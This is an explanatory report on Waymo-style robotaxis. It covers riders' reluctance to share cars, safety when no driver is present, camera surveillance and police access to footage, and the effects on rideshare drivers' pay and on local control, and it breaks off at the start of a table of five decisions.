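Waymo passengers normally don't share the car with strangers. Transport planners hope that robotaxis will eventually carry several strangers at once, because otherwise cheap driverless rides may fill the streets with nearly empty cars. Whether that happens depends on whether people are willing to sit beside a stranger with no driver there to keep order.

Clayton, Parkhurst and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 899 people in and around Bristol, England. They asked each person to think of a regular trip within the city, then showed them four driverless alternatives with a price and journey time for a trip of that length. People said whether they would use each one and, if so, what they would pay.

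| Driverless option | Would use it | Average price offered per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Privately owned car | 49.3% | £0.66 |
| Taxi to oneself | 47.5% | £0.97 |
| Taxi shared with strangers (about 6 to 10 seats) | 38.9% | £0.59 |
| Bus | 48.9% | £0.47 |

Support for the taxi was about nine percentage points lower when it was shared, and its price was 39% lower. Only 2.7% of people ranked the shared taxi first among these options and their current way of traveling. About 43% of those who said they didn't mind interacting with strangers would use the shared taxi, compared with 29% of those who did mind.

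But the bus also carries strangers, and it was about as popular as the private taxi. People may object to strangers at close quarters more than to strangers in general. They may also have preferred what they knew, because Bristol had no shared taxis of any kind. Since Clayton and colleagues didn't offer a shared taxi with a human driver, their results can't show how much of the reluctance came from the missing driver.

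In a Norwegian experiment, *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) tested how people react to having no staff on board a small self-driving bus, which they would order through an app and might share. The researchers showed 1,902 people pictures of the bus, randomly varying whether a steward was on board, whether the seats faced forward or toward the other passengers, and whether the fellow passengers were of one ethnicity or mixed. Everyone then answered 14 questions on topics such as trust, usefulness and safety, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

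None of the differences in the pictures had a detectable effect. The bus scored 3.28 without a steward and 3.27 with one. Seats facing other passengers scored 3.26 and seats facing forward 3.29, and mixed ethnicity changed the score by 0.01. No feature explained more than about 0.1% of the variation in scores (eta squared ranged from 0.000 to 0.001). With that many people, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.1 points. Personality had a small effect. Agreeable people and those open to new experiences scored the bus higher, while anxious people and those who favored a hierarchy among social groups scored it lower. Together these traits explained about 7% of the variation. Anxious people were no keener than others on having a steward.

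This result is hard to reconcile with a study by Dong and colleagues that Clayton and colleagues cite. Two thirds of its participants were willing to ride a driverless bus with a conductor on board, but only 13% without one. The difference in method may explain much of the gap. Each Norwegian participant saw only one version of the bus, with nothing to compare it to, and some probably assumed that a control center was watching anyway. Asking people directly about a bus with no staff makes them think about what could go wrong, which can exaggerate their fears. But a picture in an online survey can also fail to evoke a fear they would feel at midnight. The Norwegian sample was 63% male and only 5% were under 30, so it included few young women, who might have the most reason to worry. The experiment is good evidence that staffing doesn't much affect people's general opinion of such a service,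 but weaker evidence about whether they would board the bus late at night.

### People outside the car

A robotaxi stops when someone stands in front of it, so a hostile person can hold it in place. A human driver might reverse, shout or edge forward, while a robotaxi passenger can call for help and wait. Passengers can also feel exposed at the curb while they look for the right car. Waymo now lets riders sound the horn to find their car. It also lets them change the drop-off point during the trip, which should help if the original one looks unsafe.

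It is hard to say how common this danger is, because the companies publish no statistics on emergencies during rides. Yin and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found nothing on how fear of crime affects whether people choose a driverless vehicle. People outside the car may therefore matter more to riders than the surveys suggest, or hardly at all.

### Nobody there to help

In November 2026, passenger Stefano Scalia said he had found a loaded pistol in a Waymo he had hailed in San Francisco. KQED's *Waymo Says It's Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun* reports his account that the first support agent told him weapons weren't allowed in the cars, as if the gun were his. He said a more senior agent then proposed telling the police that he was in a Waymo with a gun. He got out and called 911 to explain that he was unarmed. Waymo says its specialist told him he was innocent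 and informed the police that he had found the gun and was waiting outside without it. The accounts conflict, but either way a frightened man had to explain himself over a speaker to someone who couldn't see the situation as a driver in the front seat would have.

The help often works, but it takes up emergency crews' time, and an ambulance service has complained. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. The remote assistant couldn't rouse him and called 911, and nearly an hour after the trip ended he woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have shaken him by the shoulder. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. If the remote assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3%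 of these passengers need to go to the hospital. Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg that companies lose much of their incentive to fix such problems when a city takes them on.

Yin and colleagues tried to measure how much personal safety matters compared with the car's driving. They asked people how far they agreed with statements about both, then estimated how much each raised trust in driverless taxis, which in turn made people choose them. Each extra point of confidence in the vehicle raised trust by 0.78 in Newcastle and 0.89 in Toronto, while each extra point of confidence in personal safety raised it by 0.30 and 0.40. By the same calculation as before, a point of personal safety was worth about £1.45 off the fare in Newcastle, and a point of vehicle safety about £3.85. This is evidence against the idea that what happens in the cabin matters most to passengers.

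The comparison may still understate the fear of being alone. Two of the three statements on personal safety were about whether cameras and an SOS button could guarantee it. The third, about worrying because there is no driver, had only about a third as much weight in the combined measure, so the personal safety figures mostly reflect trust in the equipment. The participants also only imagined a ride, and most took a taxi less than once a week.

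### Riders who feel safer without a driver

For a passenger alone at night, the driver is a stranger too, and one who controls the doors and the route. Taking the driver away removes that risk, which is the best reason to think some people, particularly women, might prefer a robotaxi. Kasendar said that his nap made him more likely to use Waymo, because "with humans you don't know what's going to happen." Cai and Wang cite a 2025 study of Chinese ride-hailing customers in which social anxiety strongly influenced their intention to switch to driverless taxis. That would make sense if some of them dislike sitting with a driver. Avoiding that discomfort has little to do with crime, but it would still lead people to use the cars.

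There is little evidence of women's views. The Women's Building, a community organization in San Francisco, was among 29 groups and individuals that supported Waymo's latest expansion in California. State officials noted that the supporters' letters mentioned benefits for women, seniors, cyclists and several other groups. Because the letters were written to back an application, and many described Waymo's work with local communities, they show that the argument has supporters but not that most women agree with it.

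Surveys of the general public, by contrast, have tended to find that women are less favourable than men towards driverless cars, or that there is no difference. *Attitudes towards privately-owned and shared autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 834 Americans in September 2018, when almost none could have taken a robotaxi. Half of the men and a quarter of the women had a positive view of self-driving cars. Only 24% of all respondents would definitely use a self-driving taxi, and 21% would share one with a stranger. Clayton and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in willingness to share a driverless taxi, although they cite other research in which women were more wary of small shared vehicles. In Newcastle, Yin and colleagues found that men had more confidence than women in how the car would drive.

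None of this contradicts the women who say they feel safer. Wang and colleagues mostly measured opinions of a technology, whereas a woman who takes a Waymo home is comparing it with a particular alternative, often an Uber driven by a man she has never met. It is reasonable to believe that some women prefer having no driver, but without a survey of women who have used both, there is no good estimate of how many.

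### Whether these fears changed any rules

Riders who dislike the cabin can stop riding, so they have less reason than a pedestrian or a taxi driver to complain to a regulator. But California's regulator, the CPUC, has required a passenger safety plan since 2020, before Waymo could charge for driverless rides. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the plan must cover how the company will protect passengers from hostile people, let them reach staff, and help them identify the right vehicle and leave it safely. The same protections must reach passengers with disabilities. California also allows strangers to share a driverless car if the company explains how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment.

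These rules require a plan but let the company decide most of what goes in it. The CPUC's list sets no maximum time for answering a call and no minimum number of staff per car, and it doesn't mention cleanliness. When Waymo revises its plan, CPUC staff check whether it covers everything on the list. Their approval of the latest version in August 2026 allowed Waymo to expand into more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai.

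The staff do ask questions, though, which slows approval. They approved Waymo's revised plans in 42 days in 2024 and 54 days in 2025, but took 198 days in 2026. In May, more than three months after Waymo applied, they asked how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when the service breaks down. The bigger expansion and the new vehicle may explain some of the delay. The two formal protests, from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee, were about blocked streets and trolley tracks, taxi drivers' jobs and local control, and did not object to the safety plan itself.

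Most of the visible changes have been to the product. Waymo's 2026 plan describes a new cabin-screen button for urgent help and a way for staff to send a replacement car when a trip is interrupted. After the gun incident, Waymo said it was reviewing its customer support. Regulators have acted much more forcefully on driving than on cleanliness or personal safety. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from state freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

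Minors riding alone are the only group the cabin rules exclude. Waymo's California permit forbids it to carry them, and its account holders in the state must be at least 18. Many parents would like a looser rule. Hundreds of families in Phoenix use Waymo's teen accounts each week, according to the company, and Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*, a San Francisco Chronicle story, describes California parents who already let their teenagers ride alone.

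The pressure to enforce the rule came from unions that represent Uber and Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo. In March 2026 the California Gig Workers Union and several locals of the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint with the CPUC. Daily Journal's *Complaint alleges Waymo illegally transported minors in driverless vehicles* reports their claim that Waymo routinely lets children ride alone. According to KALW's *Complaint filed against Waymo for illegally transporting minors* (2026), the unions say Waymo does this knowingly, and they want the state to hold it to the same standard as Uber and Lyft drivers, who also may not carry unaccompanied minors. The unions may well care about the children, but a rule about cabin safety also gave them grounds for a legal complaint that job losses alone would not have.

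The CPUC hasn't yet written detailed rules on the question. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that Commissioner Matthew Baker published in September, would require companies to plan for the risks passengers face at airports. It leaves the transport of unaccompanied minors to a later decision.

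## Surveillance and police access to recordings

Waymo's staff can use the cabin cameras to spot a child riding alone, but those cameras also record every adult passenger. The cameras on the outside film everyone the car passes. Some privacy advocates see this as the main drawback of robotaxis, because most of the people affected get nothing from the service. Chris Gilliard, a fellow at the Social Science Research Council, calls the cars "essentially surveillance cameras on wheels." In The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, Gilliard argues that people should be able to go about their lives unwatched unless someone suspects them of a crime.

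Cameras on shops, doorbells and traffic lights already film city streets, but privacy advocates argue that a robotaxi covers far more ground than a fixed camera. A detective who wants its video can send one request to one company, which has a team to deal with the police, instead of knocking on every door in a neighborhood. The cars also film while driving empty, when nobody is getting a ride in return. This objection is not about how well the cars drive, and good driving makes it stronger, because a safe and popular fleet films more people.

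### What the cars record and how long it lasts

Waymo's Jaguar has 29 external cameras, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. It also has radar, lidar and external microphones for detecting sirens, and Waymo says it limits how much human speech the microphones pick up. Inside the car, Waymo records video throughout the trip, but audio only when a rider calls support or turns on the microphones (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* lists checking for dirt, finding lost items, helping in emergencies and enforcing the rules among the uses of cabin video. Staff sometimes watch live in what the company calls "more urgent circumstances," as KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* reports. Waymo also trains models on cabin video. In PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis' Interior Cameras to Personalize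 Ads*, the company said riders would be able to opt out of the training.

Waymo says it did not design its systems to identify individuals from the outside video. A person watching the video might still recognize someone, and Waymo acknowledges in the European part of its privacy policy that the recordings may include faces and license plates. Uber, which collects similar video with partners to develop self-driving cars, says it does not blur faces because the software has to learn what real ones look like.

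Waymo gives no time limit for keeping video. It promises to keep personal information no longer than it reasonably needs to, but its reasons for keeping it include improving its products, which has no end date. On January 9, 2026, a thief took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, had it wait during the burglary, and left in it with stolen activewear, according to Fox News' *Thief uses Waymo as a getaway car*. When police obtained a warrant in April, Waymo had already deleted the cabin video but still had footage from outside, with the faces blurred, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Shoplifter Escapes in Waymo After Interior Footage Was Erased*. Waymo had therefore kept the cabin video for less than four months and the street video for longer. This is a single case, known from a digest of news reports. If it is typical, Waymo keeps its pictures of passersby longer than its pictures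 of the person who ordered the car.

### How police get the footage

A search warrant is the hardest way for police to get a recording, because a judge must first find probable cause to think it contains evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier, and in many investigations a prosecutor can issue one without a judge. A company can also hand the video over voluntarily, since the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts only the government. Waymo's policy lets it disclose personal information to protect the safety, rights or property of the company, its customers or others. Cruise told Bloomberg in 2023 that it would share data without a court order to help someone in imminent danger.

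Courts have not settled how far the Fourth Amendment limits police requests for this kind of video. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of where someone's phone has been, even though people make many of those movements in public. The Court added that it was not questioning ordinary security cameras. Video from a driverless fleet resembles security camera footage, but if the fleet passes the same person on many streets over many weeks, it could also provide a long record of that person's movements.

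San Francisco police had used robotaxi footage in investigations several times by 2022, when a Vice journalist obtained one of their training guides through a public records request. The three-page guide covered how officers should deal with driverless cars, according to Axios' *Self-driving cars could be potential crime witnesses* (2022). The department denied using the cars to watch people covertly, as Route Fifty's *Autonomous Vehicle Camera Footage Could Aid Police Investigations* (2022) reports.

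Bloomberg's 2023 investigation found nine warrants for video from Waymo in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, and one for video from Cruise. Judges may have sealed others. The cases included burglaries, hit-and-runs, an attempted kidnapping and the murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver, in December 2021. Detectives in the Yusufi case had noticed several Waymos passing at about the same time as a suspicious Dodge Charger, and a judge let them demand hours of footage. The Waymos had not filmed the Charger, and prosecutors won a conviction without the video. The police still received hours of street video showing people who had nothing to do with the murder.

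Footage can also clear people. A teenager in Mesa, Arizona, told police that a man had tried to force her into his vehicle while she was trying to get into a Waymo. The Waymo's recording contradicted her account, and the detective closed the case.

Waymo blurs faces and license plates in the video it gives to police. Bloomberg found two burglary warrants in which police noted the blurring and requested "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings. Three years later, investigators in the yoga studio case received video with blurred faces, so this protection has worked at least once, though it also left them without a usable picture of the thief.

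In April 2025, the Los Angeles police posted a Waymo clip on YouTube, still marked as the company's confidential information, and asked for help finding a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled (404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*). They had a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News. Few people would object to using a recording to find a hit-and-run driver, but the clip also showed the city's residents that police could get video from any Waymo that drove past.

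### The fires in Los Angeles

Two months later, during protests against federal immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles smashed the windows and slashed the tires of a row of parked Waymos, sprayed the cars with slogans against Immigration and Customs Enforcement and set them on fire. Mathews (2025) reported in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that the passengers had already got out. Waymo stopped serving downtown but kept running elsewhere in Los Angeles.

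de Guzman and Sutherland (2025), in *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, collected several explanations. Burning cars block traffic, an old protest tactic. Some people on social media called the Waymos part of a police surveillance state. Others said that burning an empty car hurts nobody, and one organizer also blamed the company for cuts to public transit. Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action* makes the best case for the surveillance motive. Police helicopters were telling the crowd "I have all of you on camera," so protesters had a reason to destroy cameras. Waymo said it didn't believe anyone had singled out its cars.

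None of these accounts comes from a person who lit a fire. Jeffrey's *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage* presents distrust of police access to the data as the motive but offers no evidence for it. Protesters also wrecked rental scooters, which had no reputation for giving data to police. People had also attacked Waymos when no protest was going on. They burned one in San Francisco in February 2024, and that July prosecutors charged a man with slashing the tires of 17 others. Surveillance probably gave some protesters a reason to choose the Waymos, but an empty car parked in the road was an easy target anyway.

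It is also doubtful that police ever used Waymo video against the protesters. Gizmodo writes that police have used robotaxi footage in protest investigations, always with warrants or subpoenas, but names no case. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), an NPR report on Michigan Public, found no evidence that police did this in Los Angeles. The protesters had no way to check, because Waymo doesn't publish the requests it receives.

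### When Waymo calls the police

On July 6, 2026, two 15-year-olds rode through San Mateo, south of San Francisco, drinking and firing water beads from a toy gun out of the window. Mehta describes what followed in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*. Waymo's system flagged the behavior, and an employee watching the live video told police that someone seemed to be firing a gun from the car and that the passengers might be drunk. The company then stopped the car in a parking lot. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that it did so by remote command. Officers approached with guns drawn and found the toy, and the pair went home with their parents. The police department posted on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" It also asked Waymo for the cabin video to help decide on charges.

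Many taxi drivers would have called the police too. Bruce Schneier, the security writer, told NPR that the cameras resemble a driver watching the back seat in the mirror. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the police gave the teenagers credit for not driving, calling the Waymo perhaps the "smartest idea yet" in their scheme. But a driver a few feet away might have seen that the gun was a toy, and might have told the pair to stop before involving anyone else. The employee had only a video feed, and the mistake about the gun sent armed officers to confront two teenagers.

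Waymo's staff made the call after watching live video and judging the matter urgent. The police had not asked the company for anything beforehand. Even a company that requires a court order for every police request can volunteer whatever it thinks the police should know.

### A policy without a count

Waymo's stated policy is stricter than the law requires. Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage that lack valid legal process, and that it also resists overly broad orders. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* presents this as remarkable from a company whose cars protesters had just burned. The "get a warrant" headlines slightly overstate the policy, because a Waymo spokesperson told Gizmodo that a subpoena would also be enough, as Jeffrey notes. Waymo does work with the police against people who damage its cars, as *Waymo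 co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism* reports.

Critics answer that outsiders can't check any of this. Waymo doesn't say how many requests it gets, how many it fights or how much video it hands over. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* reports that police requests also often come with gag orders. Google says it received nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them. NPR reports that this total includes Waymo, but readers can't tell how many of the requests involved Waymo. If Google can publish a total despite gag orders, Waymo probably could too. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company fights half of its requests or only two a year.

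### Riders who don't mind and bystanders nobody asked

Most riders seem to tolerate the cameras. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had ridden robotaxis in Chinese cities within the previous six months, and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the riders were indifferent to recording, and some said that cameras were everywhere already or that their lives were too dull for anyone to watch. Several found a camera less intrusive than a driver, who might listen to a conversation and remember it. They accepted recording for purposes such as finding lost items and stopping people from smoking, and worried more about leaks than about being filmed.

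The riders were between 19 and 29 years old, and 16 of the 18 had used Baidu's service. Deng and He found them through social media and personal referrals. Participants had to have ridden recently, which excluded anyone who avoided robotaxis because of the cameras. Some of the indifference was closer to resignation. One rider pointed out that there was no realistic way to opt out, and another believed, wrongly, that the cabin camera worked only during calls. Riders also wanted to know when staff could watch them and who could retrieve the video. The study is good evidence that cameras don't drive away young people who already use the service in China, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

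American riders do at least accept a privacy policy in the app, although few people read such policies closely. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, told NPR that riders probably never learn all the ways companies will use the data. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, added that a car with no one else in it feels private.

Bystanders don't consent to being filmed by robotaxis. Only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car by July 2026, according to a Pew Research Center survey that NPR cites, so most of the people a robotaxi films have never used the service. They can't refuse except by staying off the street, and they rarely know which car filmed them or when. A rider who doesn't mind being recorded can't consent for them. Gilliard worries about the accumulation of recordings. The usual reply, that anyone in a public street can already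 be seen and photographed, is true of each moment taken alone, but no passerby remembers everyone on a street, and no detective could search a passerby's memory months later.

In Britain, people on the street have some rights over the recordings. Anyone who thinks a Waymo car filmed them can use an online form to ask for a copy or for deletion. The applicant must give a precise time and place, and then receives about 30 seconds of blurred video (Waymo). But British law doesn't require Waymo to ask permission before filming, and the company relies mainly on "legitimate interests," a legal ground for processing personal data without consent.

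### Replacing the driver with a camera

A robotaxi could drive without its cabin cameras. They are there because no driver is watching the passengers, so the riders who most want someone to watch over them at night are asking for the recordings that privacy advocates want less of. The car does need its outside cameras to see the road, but it doesn't need to keep the video afterward. Stored street video helps Waymo train its software and show who caused a crash. These are good reasons to keep some of it, but weaker than the need to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

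Acquisti doubts that companies have to monitor people at all, and thinks they can build privacy protections into the cars. A company might delete cabin video within days unless someone reports a problem, or blur street video when storing it instead of when the police ask for it. Quick deletion would protect thousands of passengers, but a woman who took three months to report an assault in the car would have no video as evidence. Any retention period involves a similar trade-off, and Waymo does not currently publish the one it uses.

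California's regulators have done more to encourage surveillance of passengers than to limit it. The CPUC requires companies to have a passenger safety plan, and cameras are the obvious way to meet that requirement. Privacy concerns did produce one permit condition. Since 2018 the DMV has required companies that test cars without a driver to tell passengers what personal information they may collect and how they will use it. The rule requires only disclosure, and it does not cover people on the sidewalk. Broader privacy laws in California, Texas and Virginia give residents rights to see and delete their data, but legislators wrote them for businesses in general.

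Privacy has played little part in the decisions that stopped or restricted the cars. California acted against Cruise and Waymo over their driving and, in Cruise's case, concealment. Neither of the two formal protests against Waymo's latest expansion there was about recordings. In Congress, worries about recordings tend to be about foreign remote staff and Chinese-made vehicles more than the pedestrians being filmed. Police departments could be powerful allies for people who object to the filming, but they benefit from the footage.

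San Francisco police hoped to use Waymo video to solve burglaries, including one at John McCammon's apartment. He told Bloomberg he had mixed feelings about giving police a new tool. Waymo's help was unlikely to change his view of the cars, which he called a "constant irritant." They passed his home so often that he had considered complaining to the local government, which had no power to remove them.

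## Jobs and local control

San Francisco's elected supervisors had little more power over the cars than McCammon did. In 2023, as Waymo prepared to start charging for rides, it asked them to approve a 44-space parking garage on land it already owned. A retired member of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, objected that Waymo might one day run automated deliveries from the site. Waymo said only employees would park there and that it had no plans for a delivery service. The supervisors unanimously rejected the garage. A few months later, over the city's objections, the CPUC let Waymo charge for rides. In Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, Timothy Lee suggests the vote let the supervisors vent their frustration at a state law that gave them almost no say over the cars.

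Lost work is the clearest objection to robotaxis that isn't about how well they drive. Drivers' unions and many city councils think the main questions are who loses income and who gets to decide. These questions are separate in principle, since a city with full control could welcome the cars and a state could compensate drivers without asking any city. Unions press for local control largely because they have more influence over a city council than over a governor.

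### The case for drivers and councils

Robotaxis bring small benefits to many riders, while the losses fall on a smaller group who often have little to fall back on. That group includes people who drive part-time as well as full-time drivers. Velazquez (2026) reports that unions for cleaners, security guards and airport workers in Washington, DC, opposed a robotaxi bill because thousands of their members drive for Uber or Lyft to top up their wages. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram describes this income as the difference between making the rent and missing it.

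Taxi drivers also remember what happened when Uber arrived. New York City used to sell a limited number of medallions, the permits that allow a yellow cab to operate, and by 2014 some cost more than $1 million. Uber then put tens of thousands of cars on the same streets without buying any. Medallion prices collapsed, and many drivers still owed the loans they had used to buy them. Zohran Mamdani, then a state legislator and now the city's mayor, joined a hunger strike by indebted drivers in 2021. Drivers who lived through this have good reason to want protection before driverless cars arrive, while they still have bargaining power.

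Other workers facing automation have bargained with their employers. Prof G Media's *The War on Waymo* recalls that longshoremen failed to stop the shipping container in the 1960s but first won severance funds and job guarantees. Elevator operators fought automatic elevators and lost their jobs. Uber and Lyft drivers have less leverage than the longshoremen did, because Waymo doesn't employ them or need their cooperation. They can make Waymo negotiate only through government, which helps explain why they take their dispute to city councils.

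City councils argue that they should have a say because residents live with the traffic and the lost jobs, and the council is the body residents can most easily reach. At a four-hour hearing in Boston on July 24, 2025, City Councilor Benjamin Weber was troubled that Waymo had been mapping the streets in detail without any community process. Councilor Erin Murphy wanted the city to hear everyone before it did something it couldn't reverse. Her concern is realistic, because once hundreds of thousands of people use a service every week, a council that withdraws it is taking something away from voters.

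Another councilor, Julia Mejia, objected even to Waymo's name for its software, the Waymo Driver, because "Waymo is a robot." She complained that the service would let people choose not to support human workers. Most economists see that choice as the benefit, but Mejia thinks the city shouldn't offer it, however low the crash rate.

### Lee's reply

Lee answers that a ban would make everyone in a city worse off to protect a small group. He thinks that keeping Waymo out is more likely to increase deaths than reduce them, and that the same technology could also deliver groceries cheaply, haul freight and let commuters watch a film on the way to work. He imagines Boston, Chicago and Seattle in 2035 with streets much like today's, while people in Miami and Dallas take these services for granted. He compares the unions' demands to the rules and vetoes that have made housing scarce in many of the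 same cities.

Lee also claims that compromise won't work, because the unions want to prevent deployment altogether, not make it safer. The evidence is mixed. In Washington the unions opposed a bill that taxed robotaxis partly to help drivers, which supports Lee. But the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union is bargaining as though the cars will stay. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the union has proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride, which a city could easily grant, to fund job training and other help for drivers who leave the trade. The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up at Atlanta's airport, where fares are reliable.

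Lee is more persuasive about the downsides of a ban than about who should decide. He advises Democratic governors to say no to the Teamsters, which assumes the decision belongs to governors. The usual argument for state control is that taxi trips often cross city boundaries, and Los Angeles County alone contains 88 cities. If each could require a human in the car, a few councils could disrupt service across the whole region. An organized group also needs to win over far fewer people in one council than in a legislature. But cities regulated ordinary taxis for decades despite the same difficulty.

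### Driver pay where robotaxis operate

If robotaxis are taking work from drivers, the effect should show in the five American metropolitan areas where they have operated longest. The best data come from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings through its app and sells analysis of them. Its 2025 figures supported the drivers' claim that they are losing work to robotaxis.

| Measure | Period | Robotaxi cities | Whole country |
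|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | July 2024 to July 2025 | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
| Hourly pay | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Los Angeles −3.7%, San Francisco −1.7%, Phoenix −0.4% | +1.8% |
| Trips per hour | Late 2024 to late 2025 | −5.3% | −2.6% |

The July figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and the later hourly figures come from its *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Gridwise Analytics (2026) published the trip counts in January, including a drop of nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Trips per hour matter because drivers earn little or nothing while they wait.

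By late 2025, drivers' hourly pay in Los Angeles had fallen about 5.5 percentage points behind the national trend. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* puts gross pay at $24.41 per working hour, before fuel and car expenses. At that rate, a 5.5% gap would be worth about $1.30 an hour, or a little over $50 in a 40-hour week. That is a serious loss for a driver already short of rent, though much smaller than losing the job.

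The newer data complicate this. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2024 with the same quarter of 2026. Over that period, San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. The median fare stayed at $16.95, but the fee that Uber or Lyft kept from the median trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. The companies' percentage cut fell 17.6% across the five robotaxi markets, while it rose 6.9% in the rest of the country. Bonuses in the robotaxi markets nearly tripled, from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip.

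One plausible explanation is that Uber and Lyft are giving up part of their margin to keep drivers and riders from leaving while Waymo competes for fares. If so, the platforms have so far lost more money to robotaxis in San Francisco than drivers have. But the fee rate fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates on a large scale, so competition from robotaxis doesn't have this effect everywhere. Using Gridwise's data, Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

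Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in these markets. Average earnings also leave out drivers who have quit. If a third of a city's drivers quit, the rest might each get more trips and earn more, even though drivers as a group had lost income. The number of people who stopped driving would be more informative than the pay of those who remain. The Atlanta union says its members earn less and wait longer, but it told the city council that it had collected no hard data, only complaints and screenshots from a group chat.

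Platforms also influence who loses work. In Atlanta, riders can hail a Waymo through Uber's app, so Uber's software decides which trips go to a human driver. UCLA Anderson Review summarizes research suggesting that adding robotaxis to a ride-hailing fleet needn't hurt drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns rides. A rule about dispatch could therefore protect some drivers without banning any cars, but none of the five decisions described below included one.

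### How many jobs are at risk

Drivers' losses will grow as robotaxi fleets expand. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected robotaxis would have about 8% of the American ride-hailing market by 2030, up from less than 1% in 2025. S&P Global doesn't expect them to overtake human drivers until about 2041. Both forecasts suggest that most of today's drivers will have years to adjust, though drivers in San Francisco will have far less time than those in Omaha.

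A rough calculation from Waymo's size supports the same conclusion. About 4,000 cars making 500,000 trips a week is 125 trips per car. A person who completes two trips an hour for 40 hours makes 80, so each Waymo does the work of about one and a half full-time drivers. The present fleet would replace about 6,000 full-time drivers, and the planned fleet of 20,000 would replace about 31,000. This overstates the loss, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed home. But many drivers work part time, so the lost work would be spread over more people than this count of full-time drivers.

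The companies create some jobs too. By this estimate, each Cruise car displaced about as many people as the 1.5 operations workers it employed. But companies have a strong incentive to lower that ratio, and a driver who chose the work for its flexible hours may not want a shift in a depot. For driving as a whole, including trucks, the economist Erica Groshen and colleagues estimated in 2018 that automation would displace 1.3 to 2.3 million American workers over about 30 years. The Teamsters care so much about taxis because of trucks, where a rule requiring a person in every automated vehicle would protect many more of their members.

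### What the public expects

UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes urban planning professor Behram Wali's analysis of 4,631 adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey. About 85% shared the drivers' forecast, saying that ride-hailing and delivery drivers would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, and only about 6% thought they would narrow it. More than 62% probably or definitely wouldn't want to ride in one.

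People gave these answers between November 1 and 7, 2021, when hardly anyone outside the Phoenix area could hail a driverless car, so the survey records what people imagined. A Pew poll from February 2026, which Rogelberg cites, found 71% at least somewhat uncomfortable with riding in a self-driving car. The two figures can't show a trend because the questions were different, but they give no sign that five years of service had reassured most people.

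Wali concludes that willingness to ride is directly tied to fear of job losses and inequality, and wants governments to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. But in his own results, people with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of the cars were more willing to ride and also more likely to expect the cars to disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. Many people who expect job losses may still think the benefits outweigh them, as Kelsey Piper does. In Pew Research Center's own report on its driverless-car questions, 72% of respondents also expected gains for older people and people with disabilities.

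The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that the public would vote against robotaxis over jobs. It does show that a politician who raises the threat to jobs won't have to persuade most people that it is real.

### Five decisions

Job losses have been a leading argument in most recent disputes over driverless cars, and what the law already permitted has often mattered more than the vote.

| Place | What happened | Vote | Legal effect |
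|---|---|---|---|
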